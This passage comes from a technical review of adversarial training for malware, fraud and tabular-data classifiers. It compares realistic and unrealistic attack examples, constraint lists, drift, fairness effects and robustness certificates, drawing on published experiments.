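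The text similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. Dyrmishi and colleagues computed them in the network's last hidden layer, just before its final decision. Any attack that makes the network classify a negative review as positive has to push the text's representation there towards the positive side. The measure therefore reflects the attacks' effect on the classification more than their changes to the text, and two quite different attacks could have a high cosine similarity.

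High similarity also can't explain why misspellings worked at most about half as well as synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to coverage instead. On positive film reviews, TextFooler's synonym examples had a dispersion score 71.7% higher than DeepWordBug's misspellings, so they seemed to reach more of the model's weak spots. But the score adds up every example's distance from the centre of its group, so an attack that produces more successful examples can score higher without spreading them more widely. The average distance would have been a better test.

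### The malware result mixes realism with size

For malware, the unrealistic examples differed from AIMED's in several ways besides realism. A random forest has no useful gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD against a neural network trained on the same files. The resulting examples exploited that network's weaknesses, which the forest may not share.

The changes were also tiny. The researchers used a budget of 0.1 because PGD's largest L2 distance stopped growing at larger budgets. That distance remained far below AIMED's largest. An L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over the 24,081 mutable features would alter each by about 0.0006. A tree that splits a yes-or-no feature at 0.5 would send the altered record down the same branch as the original, so for the original forest the altered record is practically a duplicate.

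Retraining could even teach the forest a useless rule. The forest could place a threshold just above zero and label any record with a tiny fraction in a yes-or-no column as malware. That rule would classify the PGD examples correctly, but no real file would trigger it.

MoEvA2 doesn't use gradients, so it didn't need the stand-in network, and its examples were feasible. Retraining on them still didn't help, so the stand-in network and broken constraints can't be the whole explanation. But MoEvA2's changes were as small as PGD's. In this experiment, every unhelpful attack made small changes and the only helpful one, AIMED, made large changes, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from realism.

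AIMED's average change of 42.26 also needs some caution, because the paper probably swapped two standard deviations. It lists 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. If they were swapped, a few enormous changes raised AIMED's average, and its typical change was much smaller.

A cleaner experiment would let all the attacks change examples by the same distance and would include a second realistic attack for testing. If large but impossible changes then helped as much as AIMED's, the size of the changes would be the main explanation. If they still failed to help, the case for realism would be much stronger.

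Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, they won't help at all, however large the computational budget. Their malware test supports this for more examples of the same kind, but it doesn't show that examples with larger changes would also fail.

### The claim that unconstrained training is enough

In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an early preprint of the work that introduced CAA, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) state that adversarial training with unconstrained examples is sufficient for tabular data. They trained TabTransformer, RLN and VIME on examples that didn't have to obey the constraints, then attacked the networks with examples that did.

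The preprint includes a long MoEvA2 search against both the undefended and the hardened networks, with 200 generations of 200 new candidates each. This test is more demanding than the one that produced the scores in the previous section. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, before and after hardening.

| Network | URL (phishing) | LCLD (loans) | CTU-13 (botnets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 13.4 → 40.3 | 7.6 → 66.4 | 1.0 → 96.8 |
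| TabTransformer | 5.6 → 41.5 | 17.9 → 71.4 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| VIME | 29.3 → 58.9 | 33.2 → 24.9 | 1.3 → 90.7 |

The claim holds up well on botnet traffic. The undefended RLN and VIME networks looked fairly or partly robust under a short search, but a long search succeeded against them almost every time. After training on impossible records, both withstood the long search. This agrees with the FENCE result, which came from a different attack and different networks.

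"Sufficient" is too strong a word for the other two datasets. The hardened networks still misclassified 41% to 60% of the attacked phishing addresses. On the loan data, hardening made VIME slightly easier for MoEvA2 to fool, although VIME's result against the full CAA attack improved from 6.6% to 14.7%.

Simonetto and colleagues also didn't train any of these networks on feasible examples, so their results show that infeasible examples often help, but not whether feasible ones would help more. On the loan data, where nearly every change that ignores the instalment formula breaks it, the difference could be large.

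### A realistic attack can be too narrow

Bostani and colleagues examined the same question for Android malware with the Rubik framework, training more than 1,000 detectors over six months. They limited the number of features an attack could change and used the same limit in training and testing. A difference in the size of the changes is therefore less likely to distort the comparison, as it may have done with AIMED.

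The realistic attacks were PK-Greedy, which has full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which doesn't. The unrealistic ones were PGD and JSMA.

The neural network trained on PK-Greedy reached 63.6% against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When trained on JSMA instead, it reached 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. JSMA's examples don't have to correspond to any real app, yet training on them gave almost as much protection against PK-Greedy and far more against EvadeDroid.

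Requiring every training example to be realistic can leave a model vulnerable to new attackers. A realistic attack can make only the changes that its set of edits allows, and those edits may affect a small part of the feature space. A developer who trains on it has prepared for one attacker. An unrealistic attack can change features that this attacker never touches but another might.

It also casts doubt on AIMED's lead in the Windows experiment. If Bostani and colleagues had tested only with PK-Greedy, training on PK-Greedy would have looked slightly better than training on JSMA. In the text experiment, protection against TextFooler did carry over to PWWS, but both attacks replace words with synonyms.

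### When realism matters for Android detectors

The results changed with the feature representation. Bostani and colleagues ran the experiments above on the 10,000 most informative features of DREBIN, a sparse representation, then repeated them on RAMDA, a dense representation with only 379 features. On RAMDA, a neural network or decision tree trained on EvadeDroid resisted both realistic attacks well. A linear support vector machine (SVM) trained the same way reached 31.7% against PK-Greedy, compared with 0.5% on DREBIN.

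With fewer features, two attacks are more likely to alter the same ones. Bostani and colleagues checked this by counting how often each feature changed during training and during the test attack. Where robustness carried over from EvadeDroid to PK-Greedy, the two attacks often changed the same features. They found a similar overlap for JSMA, which also gave fairly good protection on RAMDA. This matches the port 443 result for botnets, although both patterns were observed after the fact. A direct test would keep the attack fixed and vary which features it may change.

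Realistic examples had a clearer advantage on unaltered apps. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The budget is the same within each row but differs between rows.

| Model | Features | Undefended | Trained on PGD | Trained on JSMA | Trained on PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | DREBIN | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Decision tree | DREBIN | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Linear SVM | DREBIN | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
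| Neural network | RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Decision tree | RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Linear SVM | RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |

The neural network lost almost no performance when trained on impossible examples, presumably because it can curve its decision boundary around them. The linear model can only tilt or shift its boundary, so defending against impossible apps makes it less accurate on real ones. Its F1 score on RAMDA fell from 71.3% to 51.8% after retraining with PGD, but only to 70.9% with PK-Greedy.

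About one app in ten in these datasets is malicious. If a detector with an F1 score of 51.8% caught 90% of the malware, nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. With PGD budgets of 50 to 60 changes on RAMDA, the linear model was the most robust of the three model types against PK-Greedy, at 74.6% to 77.6%. But its F1 score was 51.8% at a budget of 25 and 51.0% at 65, so at the budgets in between it was probably close to useless for screening ordinary apps.

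From experiments like these, Bostani and colleagues draw four conclusions about training:

- The type of model largely determines the cost. They prefer deep networks, and advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the changes are small or the examples only mildly mislead the model.
- The share of adversarial examples controls the balance between robustness and clean performance. They recommend starting with a small share and increasing it while monitoring both.
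- Dense, low-dimensional features make hardening more effective. With these features, they favour realistic examples for deep networks. For non-linear models on sparse features, they consider unrealistic examples acceptable.
- Training should cover the features that likely attacks would change. Smoother decision boundaries are not a reliable sign of robustness. The decision tree that became much easier to fool when its training budget rose from 50 to 55 had a slightly smoother boundary afterwards.

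The third recommendation is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on two feature sets that differ in both density and the information they record about each app. The two realistic attacks may also be able to change more of one set than the other. A developer using a different feature set would still need to test whether the recommendation holds for it.

They also identify four common mistakes in evaluation, three of which came up earlier: ignoring how robust each model was before training, relying on file changes that preprocessing might remove, and testing only against an attacker with full knowledge. Testing only against such an attacker can miss weaknesses, since most of the PGD-trained networks on DREBIN resisted PK-Greedy better than they resisted EvadeDroid, which knows less about the detector.

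The remaining mistake, in their view, is assuming that repeating an experiment and averaging the results makes it reliable. They consider this too demanding for large studies and recommend fixed random seeds instead. But repeated runs would show whether the decision tree's collapse at a budget of 55 came from the budget or from an unlucky training run. A fixed seed can't show this because it only makes the same result repeatable.

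### Whether more examples help

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that adding more unrealistic examples had a negligible effect, but Bostani and colleagues found that more examples often helped in their Android experiments. They varied the share of malware they attacked in each epoch from 10% to 100%, with a budget of 50 changes, and the linear model's relative gain on DREBIN rose above 60% in some cases.

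Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Bostani and colleagues generated new examples against the current model throughout training, so each additional example could reveal a remaining weakness. For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues generated their examples only once. Their PGD examples were made using another model and barely changed the features, so four times as many of these near-duplicates would give a forest little more to learn.

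The text experiment doesn't fit this explanation as easily. Its changes were as large as the realistic ones, and the researchers generated new examples in every epoch, but more training didn't help. The limit there probably came from the kind of change. A model can learn to handle any number of misspellings without learning that "faintly" can replace "poorly".

More examples can therefore help only if the attack can find the relevant weaknesses and has not yet found them all. Letting the attack change each example more has limits too. When Bostani and colleagues raised the PGD training budget on DREBIN from 100 changes to up to 800, most models gained little or nothing, and some became less robust.

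### Working files that don't help, and broken files that do

Research on detectors that read a program's raw bytes gives the most direct evidence that realism is neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) hardened one such neural network, MalConv, against Disp, Kreuk and IPR, three attacks that change a file while preserving its function.

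The researchers trained some networks on files with random changes of the same kinds that the attacks make, and others on files with guided changes, chosen because they mislead the network. Both kinds of change were meant to leave the files working. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after training, averaged over attack budgets where there were several. The guided figure for IPR is the best that the researchers report.

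| Attack | Original network | Trained on random changes | Trained on guided changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 90 | 78 | 13 |
| Kreuk | 84 | 79 | 30 |
| IPR | 26 | 26 | 6 |

The random changes were just as realistic, but training on them did little or nothing. A training example has to expose a weakness, and most working files don't. The IPR comparison is less even than the others because the researchers stopped training on random changes after 25,000 batches instead of 55,000.

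The guided examples didn't have to be as strong as the attack in the test. Lucas and colleagues let the test attack make up to 200 passes over each file. Training on Disp examples made with a single pass still cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 30%. Ten passes cut it to 9%, and the best configuration cut it to 5%. The tests used the same 100 malicious files, with five repetitions, so small differences between configurations may not be meaningful.

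This shortcut matters because generating full-strength examples would have taken too long. At the original speed of 4,424 seconds per file, one epoch of IPR training would have taken about 31 years on a single worker. With weaker attacks, faster code and more than 140 parallel workers, an epoch took between one and ten days.

Protection also carried over between attacks, but unevenly. Training on single-pass Disp examples reduced IPR's success by 26% and Kreuk's by only 6%. Using ten passes reduced both success rates by at least another 20%. The researchers suggest that the early passes resemble the changes IPR makes, while the later ones teach the network to resist the carefully chosen bytes that Kreuk relies on. Training on three kinds of attack is a more dependable defence than relying on transfer, because the resulting network came close to the best result against each.

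Realistic examples can also damage a detector. When Lucas and colleagues trained a network on Kreuk examples at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% of the file size, the share of unaltered malware it caught fell from 96% to 17%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files, and attacks succeeded more often. Training at 1% alone avoided this and gave some protection at the larger budgets. Bostani and colleagues found that realistic examples preserved clean performance, but that result evidently depends on the model and the size of the changes.

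The same group then dropped the requirement that the modified programs still run. Their Greedy method replaces the bytes that most influence the network's decision with more misleading ones. The resulting programs usually don't run, so they are useless to an attacker. Training on these broken files gave some robustness against all three attacks, though much less than adversarial training did, and it severely reduced accuracy on ordinary files.

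GreedyBlock, an improved version, removed both drawbacks. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* that it produced detectors that were on average 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on ordinary files than earlier methods, with 91% less computation. It also outperformed adversarial training that used working files. GreedyBlock therefore improved both protection and speed, whereas the earlier case for using easily computed examples accepted that developers might have to give up some protection for speed.

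This is consistent with the failure of PGD on Windows malware. GreedyBlock trains a neural network on examples made for that kind of model, while the PGD examples were made using a stand-in network and then used to train a forest. Greedy methods also change bytes that the detector reads directly. A detector that computes thousands of summary features from a file might not benefit from broken files in the same way.

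### Collected examples and their labels

A developer can also use someone else's examples instead of generating them. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) published 77,943 altered Windows files made with five existing tools designed to preserve function. They note that bugs sometimes produce faulty files, but they didn't test whether each file still works, so an unknown share of the examples is unrealistic.

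Researchers added features from altered malware files to the training data of boosted-tree classifiers and measured how many held-out altered files escaped detection. The original classifiers missed 26.1% of these held-out files in a collection sorted by malware family and 72.9% in a more varied collection sorted by malware type. Adding correctly labelled examples generally reduced both rates. The same tools produced the held-out files and the altered training files, so the improvement may not extend to a new attack.

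Wrong labels did far more harm than a few broken files are likely to do. In the family collection, when altered malware labelled as benign made up just 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that escaped detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. When a tenth of the added files had the wrong label, they still mostly helped. At a fifth, they made the classifier clearly worse in the family collection but not in the type collection. F1 scores on ordinary files hardly changed in most of these tests, so a developer who looked only at them would probably miss the problem.

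In ordinary retraining, each altered file keeps the label of the known malicious file it was made from, so this error is easy to avoid. It becomes a risk when a company collects suspicious files and lets another detector label them, because a successful adversarial example may fool that detector too. Košťál and Jureček designed their experiment around this situation.

### Testing cheap examples before relying on them

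Developers can find out whether unrealistic examples are enough without generating realistic ones for the whole training set. They can harden a model with a faster, unrealistic attack, then test it on a few hundred realistic examples. At AIMED's speed, attacking 200 files takes about two and a half hours. The test should include at least two realistic attacks that make different kinds of changes, since a single one would have missed the weakness to EvadeDroid.

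The developer can use the same small sample to see why training on the unrealistic attack fails to protect the model. If the attack's changes are much smaller than the realistic ones, a larger perturbation budget in training is worth trying first. If the sizes match but the attacks alter different features, the developer can steer the unrealistic attack towards the features that realistic attacks use. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose a version of this, in which PGD is guided by constraints or directions learned from a few known realistic examples, but they leave it for future work.

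## Limits in deployed systems

Most hardening experiments alter the numbers that a classifier reads. In a working system, software computes many of these numbers from earlier events, and the classifier runs alongside other checks. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacking card-fraud detectors, distinguishes a payment's raw features, such as its amount and the merchant's country, from aggregated features, which the system computes from the history of the card or the payment terminal. The classifier reads both, and hand-written rules also flag payments for investigators.

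### One altered payment, many altered features

If a fraudster makes a payment an hour later, the number of payments on that card in the past 24 hours may change, along with their total and every ratio calculated from them. An attack on the feature table can change each of these separately. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a successful attack on a logistic regression moved the derived features by about 2.2 each, while the time and amount of the payment hardly changed. The derived features are mathematical combinations of the original columns, so it's unclear what a fraudster would have to do to produce that record.

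Working backwards from the features is difficult. To raise a card's 24-hour count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to move several other payments into the window, which changes the features of those payments too. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, therefore alter the raw payment and carry the change forward. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Their procedure has four steps:

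1. Change categories and locations directly, replacing linked values together. A new card, for example, takes all its attributes from another card in the data.
2. Shift the payment by up to a week and update the profiles, which are features computed over a time window.
3. Scale the amount to between 2% and five times its original value, and update the profiles again.
4. If the fraudster has changed cards, reset the card's profiles, so that its payment count returns to 1.

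Some of these updates are exact. If a card's payments in the last hour total 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current one from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. A time shift is harder to handle, because different payments now fall inside the window and recomputing every profile would slow down training. For busy groups, such as all the customers of a large online shop, the method looks up the profile's average value at the new time. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, a regression model predicts the new profiles from the old features and the length of the delay. Melo and colleagues discarded the profiles that these models predicted badly, and discarding them hardly affected the fraud detector.

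They also applied the attack budget to the raw changes. After interviewing fraud experts, they counted a disguised network address as 3 against that budget, a false location as 4, a time shift as up to 18, a changed amount as up to 26, a new card number as 33 and a completely different card as 49.

The experiment used a boosted-tree model and about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. In each round, the researchers attacked a share of the fraudulent training payments (5% in the final setup), replaced them with the altered versions and added more trees. They measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false alarm rate of 1%. Moderate attacks cut the undefended model's score by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Retraining prevented most of this damage but lowered the score on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

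This is good evidence that retraining can work inside a realistic pipeline, but Melo and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without propagation, so we can't tell how much propagation contributed. Their method also updates only the attacked payment, even though a larger payment raises the card's total when the next payment arrives. The training data leave that later record unchanged. A developer could at least test for this by replaying a few hundred altered payments, and the later payments on the same cards, through the real feature software.

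### When the constraint list is wrong

A constraint list can omit a real rule or include a false one. If a rule is missing, the attack produces impossible records, and retraining may reduce clean accuracy to defend against them. A test that uses the same list also makes the model look easier to fool than it is. A false rule is more dangerous because it forbids records that a real attacker could produce. Neither the training attack nor the test tries those records, so the model appears robust even if they would fool it.

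False rules can look reasonable. Ben-Tov and colleagues judged their mined constraints on the bank marketing data against four rules that earlier researchers had derived. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the records, but a married student of 40 is possible, if unusual. Another requires everyone in an administrative job to have exactly a secondary education. Every record they checked satisfies this rule, but a new client in such a job could have a degree.

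Developers can find many false rules by checking them against genuine records, since one correct record that breaks a rule disproves it. The constraints mined for CaFA rejected between 4.6% and 15.3% of genuine test records across three datasets. Missing rules are harder to find because someone has to try to build the web page, program or application that corresponds to the attack's output.

The engineers who write the feature software can best supply types, ranges and formulas, because their code determines them. Relations between features often require a domain expert, and Ben-Tov and colleagues had to extract such rules by hand for the phishing data. The list also needs maintenance. A rule that loan terms are either 36 or 60 months, for example, becomes false when the lender introduces a 48-month loan. Checking recent records against the list before each round of retraining would reveal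 such outdated rules.

A lender can also enforce the rules on incoming applications. Records that break an enforced rule never reach the classifier, so the training attack can safely leave them out. A false rule then causes rejections that the lender can notice, instead of leaving a hidden weakness in the model. But enforcing CaFA's mined constraints would turn away many genuine customers, so a live check should use only well-tested rules.

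The check also catches only payments whose features contradict each other. If the bank's own software computes the aggregates, a fraudster's payment will normally have consistent features and pass. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that the other components of a deployed system may still make attacks harder, and propose testing complete systems.

### When the attack finds nothing

Retraining needs successful attacks, and some inputs may not yield any. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, states the problem formally for malware. Let V(m) be all the variants of a program m that still do its damage, and let D be the detector. The variants that evade it are

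$$E(m,D)=\{\,m' \in V(m) : D(m')=\text{benign}\,\}.$$

This set may be empty. Even if it isn't, no fixed number of search steps guarantees that an attack will find a member for every program and detector.

An empty set is good for the defender, because the detector already catches every variant those edits can produce. The shortage is a problem when evasive variants exist but the search misses them, or when a developer wants examples of a new malware family before many real ones appear. Rullo studied the second situation with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. For each of 57 families, he gave MalConv five files from that family and many from other families, then tested it on the family's ten newest files.

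He also ran 11 attacks on the five files from each family, 285 files in total. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Evasive variants | Files with no evasive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting sections and filling the gap, genetic search | 2,443 | 3.5% |
| Appending bytes, genetic search | 677 | 55% |
| Extending the file header | 272 | 44% |
| Altering existing header bytes | 148 | 67% |
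| Altering selected header fields, genetic search | 7 | 99% |
| All 11 attacks | 4,336 | 1.7% |

Most single attacks failed on a large share of the files, but the combination failed on very few. Together, the attacks produced about 15 variants per file. Rullo gives the combined yield as 1.383, but that is the average for each attack. The searches were short, with 15 steps for the gradient attacks and 80 for the genetic ones, so longer searches might have found more variants.

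The variety of the examples mattered more than their number. For a family called Vflooder, fine-tuning on five variants from the header-extension attack raised detection from one of ten test files to all ten, while fine-tuning on 49 variants from the section-shifting attack raised it only to four.

Phantomware avoids the shortage by generating no programs at all. MalConv converts each file into 128 numbers before its last layer makes a decision. Rullo selects benign files whose numbers lie close to the known malware or at the edge of the benign group. He then computes a direction Δ from the average of these files towards the average malware file, giving more weight to the numbers that best separate the two classes. A synthetic malware example is

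$$\tilde m = g + \alpha\Delta,$$

where g is one of the benign files and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. The developer labels these examples as malware and retrains only the last layer. This always produces examples, even from a single malware file.

With 50 synthetic examples per family, detection rose from 510 of the 570 test files to 558. False alarms rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%. Adversarial fine-tuning with all 11 attacks did about as well as Phantomware on all but five families. However, generating its examples took about 655 minutes per family, compared with about six for Phantomware.

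Rullo applied both methods only to the 23 families in which MalConv had missed a test file, and a developer couldn't know in advance which families those would be. He also didn't compare either method with lowering MalConv's detection threshold. The results therefore support Phantomware mainly as a faster substitute for attacking the files.

### How long the gains last

Malware changes over time, partly because its developers test it against detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and edit them until no scanner flags them. Companies respond by labelling new files and retraining their detectors, but ordinary retraining can undo the robustness gained from adversarial retraining.

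*REPLICANT* measures this on Android malware over three years. Its attack learns which code fragments from benign apps to add to a malicious app. In the table, monthly updates use 400 newly labelled apps, and both columns are percentages that summarise the whole period.

| Detector | F1 on unaltered apps | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9 |
| Undefended, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2 |
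| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Hardened, ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4 |
| Hardened, adversarial examples in every update | 49.0 | 0.6 |

The hardened detectors resisted the attack for three years without updates, but became poor at recognising ordinary new malware. Ordinary updates fixed this but made the detectors somewhat less robust to the attack. Including adversarial examples in every update preserved both robustness and the ability to recognise new malware.

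However, the attacker in this test kept the same strategy throughout. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors against attacks that used only half of the available code fragments. The attack succeeded on 8.7% of malware when limited to that half and on 91.3% when it could use all of them. The gains can disappear as soon as attackers find a new kind of edit, and the defender then has to add that edit to the training attack.

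In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) measured the trade-offs of each update. They updated a Windows malware detector every month with 500 newly labelled files, and hardened it with either PGD or MalGuise, an attack that reroutes function calls in working programs. The figures are percentages, except for the hours.

| Training examples | Hours per update | Unaltered malware caught | PGD success | MalGuise success |
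|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 0.24 | 70.3 | 100 | 12.9 |
| PGD on old and new files | 0.90 | 66.6 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| MalGuise on new malware only | 0.76 | 70.0 | 100 | 5.1 |
| MalGuise on old and new malware | 18.40 | 31.3 | 100 | 3.2 |

Attacking only the new malware is the better way to use MalGuise. It adds about half an hour per update and barely affects detection, while attacking the old malware as well takes almost 18 hours more and ruins the detector. Over a year, the first option takes about 9 hours and the second about 221. Neither protects against PGD, so a company that expects both MalGuise and PGD attacks has to train against both.

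With the less demanding option, labelling is probably a bigger burden than computation. Li and colleagues note that someone must reverse-engineer each new file or run it in an isolated environment, and neither scales well. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only when a statistical test detects a change in the data. The second approach can save work, but the test might miss a new evasion method that appears in only a few files.

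### Effects on different groups

Hardening can also change how a model treats different groups of people. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models to predict whether people in the Adult census data earn more than $50,000. The models didn't receive each person's sex, but the researchers used it to compare men with women. They tested ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training with a limit on the gap between the groups.

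The table gives the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points. The first two columns compare the shares predicted to have a high income. The last compares the shares of actual high earners that the model identifies.

| Model and training | High-income predictions, no attack | High-income predictions, under attack | High earners identified, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 18.95 | 23.85 | 12.21 |
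| Logistic regression, adversarial | 18.48 | 19.18 | 17.32 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with limit | 9.13 | 9.17 | −2.97 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 18.64 | 24.22 | 7.99 |
| Neural network, adversarial | 18.30 | 18.89 | 8.74 |
| Neural network, adversarial with limit | 10.04 | 9.59 | −8.70 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the widening that the attack caused, but hardly changed the existing gap. In the logistic regression, it also widened the gap among actual high earners by about five points. Some of that increase may be chance, because the standard deviations for that measure were above four points across only three runs.

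The limit requires the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities to stay below 0.015, which allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. It roughly halved the gap in predictions, but lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by 4.59 points for the logistic regression under attack and 3.11 for the neural network.

But the limit also reversed the gap among high earners. In the logistic regression, the share of high-earning men that the model identified fell by 15.75 points, while the share for women rose by 4.54. That relative shift of about 20.3 points exceeded the original gap of 17.32, so women ended up ahead. Most of the improvement in the overall gap came from predicting high incomes for fewer men. If a bank used these predictions to decide who got a loan, it would move closer to parity mainly by refusing more men.

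Rivas and Frank used one dataset and an attack that ignored relations between features, so these effects may differ in size in other systems. A developer can measure the same rates before and after hardening if the data include group membership.

### Failed attacks and proofs

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. A certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer, gives a lower limit. If the best available attack succeeds on 200 of 1,000 fraudulent records and a developer can certify 650, between 650 and 800 records are robust.

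For a linear model, the margin formula is already a certificate. The record in the earlier example scores 1.0, and an attack with a budget of 0.3 can lower that score by at most 0.9, so every attack within that budget fails.

Tree ensembles also allow proofs of robustness, because their thresholds divide the possible records into a finite number of regions with constant scores. These proofs take much longer than training, but they are practical for forests that train in seconds. However, they cover only changes that stay within a small, separate limit on each feature. A fraudster who switches cards changes many aggregated features by large amounts at once, so a proof would have to cover every feature vector that the pipeline could compute from the permitted raw changes. Melo and colleagues tested such changes only by attacking the model.

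Malware detectors can be designed with a robustness guarantee. If a linear detector gives no negative weight to any feature an attacker can add to a file, adding features can never make the file look safer. But the detector then has to ignore any sign of harmlessness that an attacker could copy. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proposes a more general architecture with guaranteed robustness. It also proposes a second method, ERDALT, for features that attackers can easily manipulate, but ERDALT's robustness is only empirical. The paper reports a limited loss of detection performance.

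*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) instead describes a detector that classifies many copies of a file, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. A statistical formula, the Wilson interval, then gives a lower bound on that label's true share across noisy copies. If 950 of 1,000 copies are labeled "malware", for example, the 95% interval starts at about 93.5%. The paper reports no loss of baseline accuracy for either boosted trees or MalConv, but the detector has to classify each file many times. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers only bounded changes, so it may not hold against an attacker who adds a large amount of code.

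Certificates also require repeated work, because each monthly update produces a new model that proofs about the old one don't cover.
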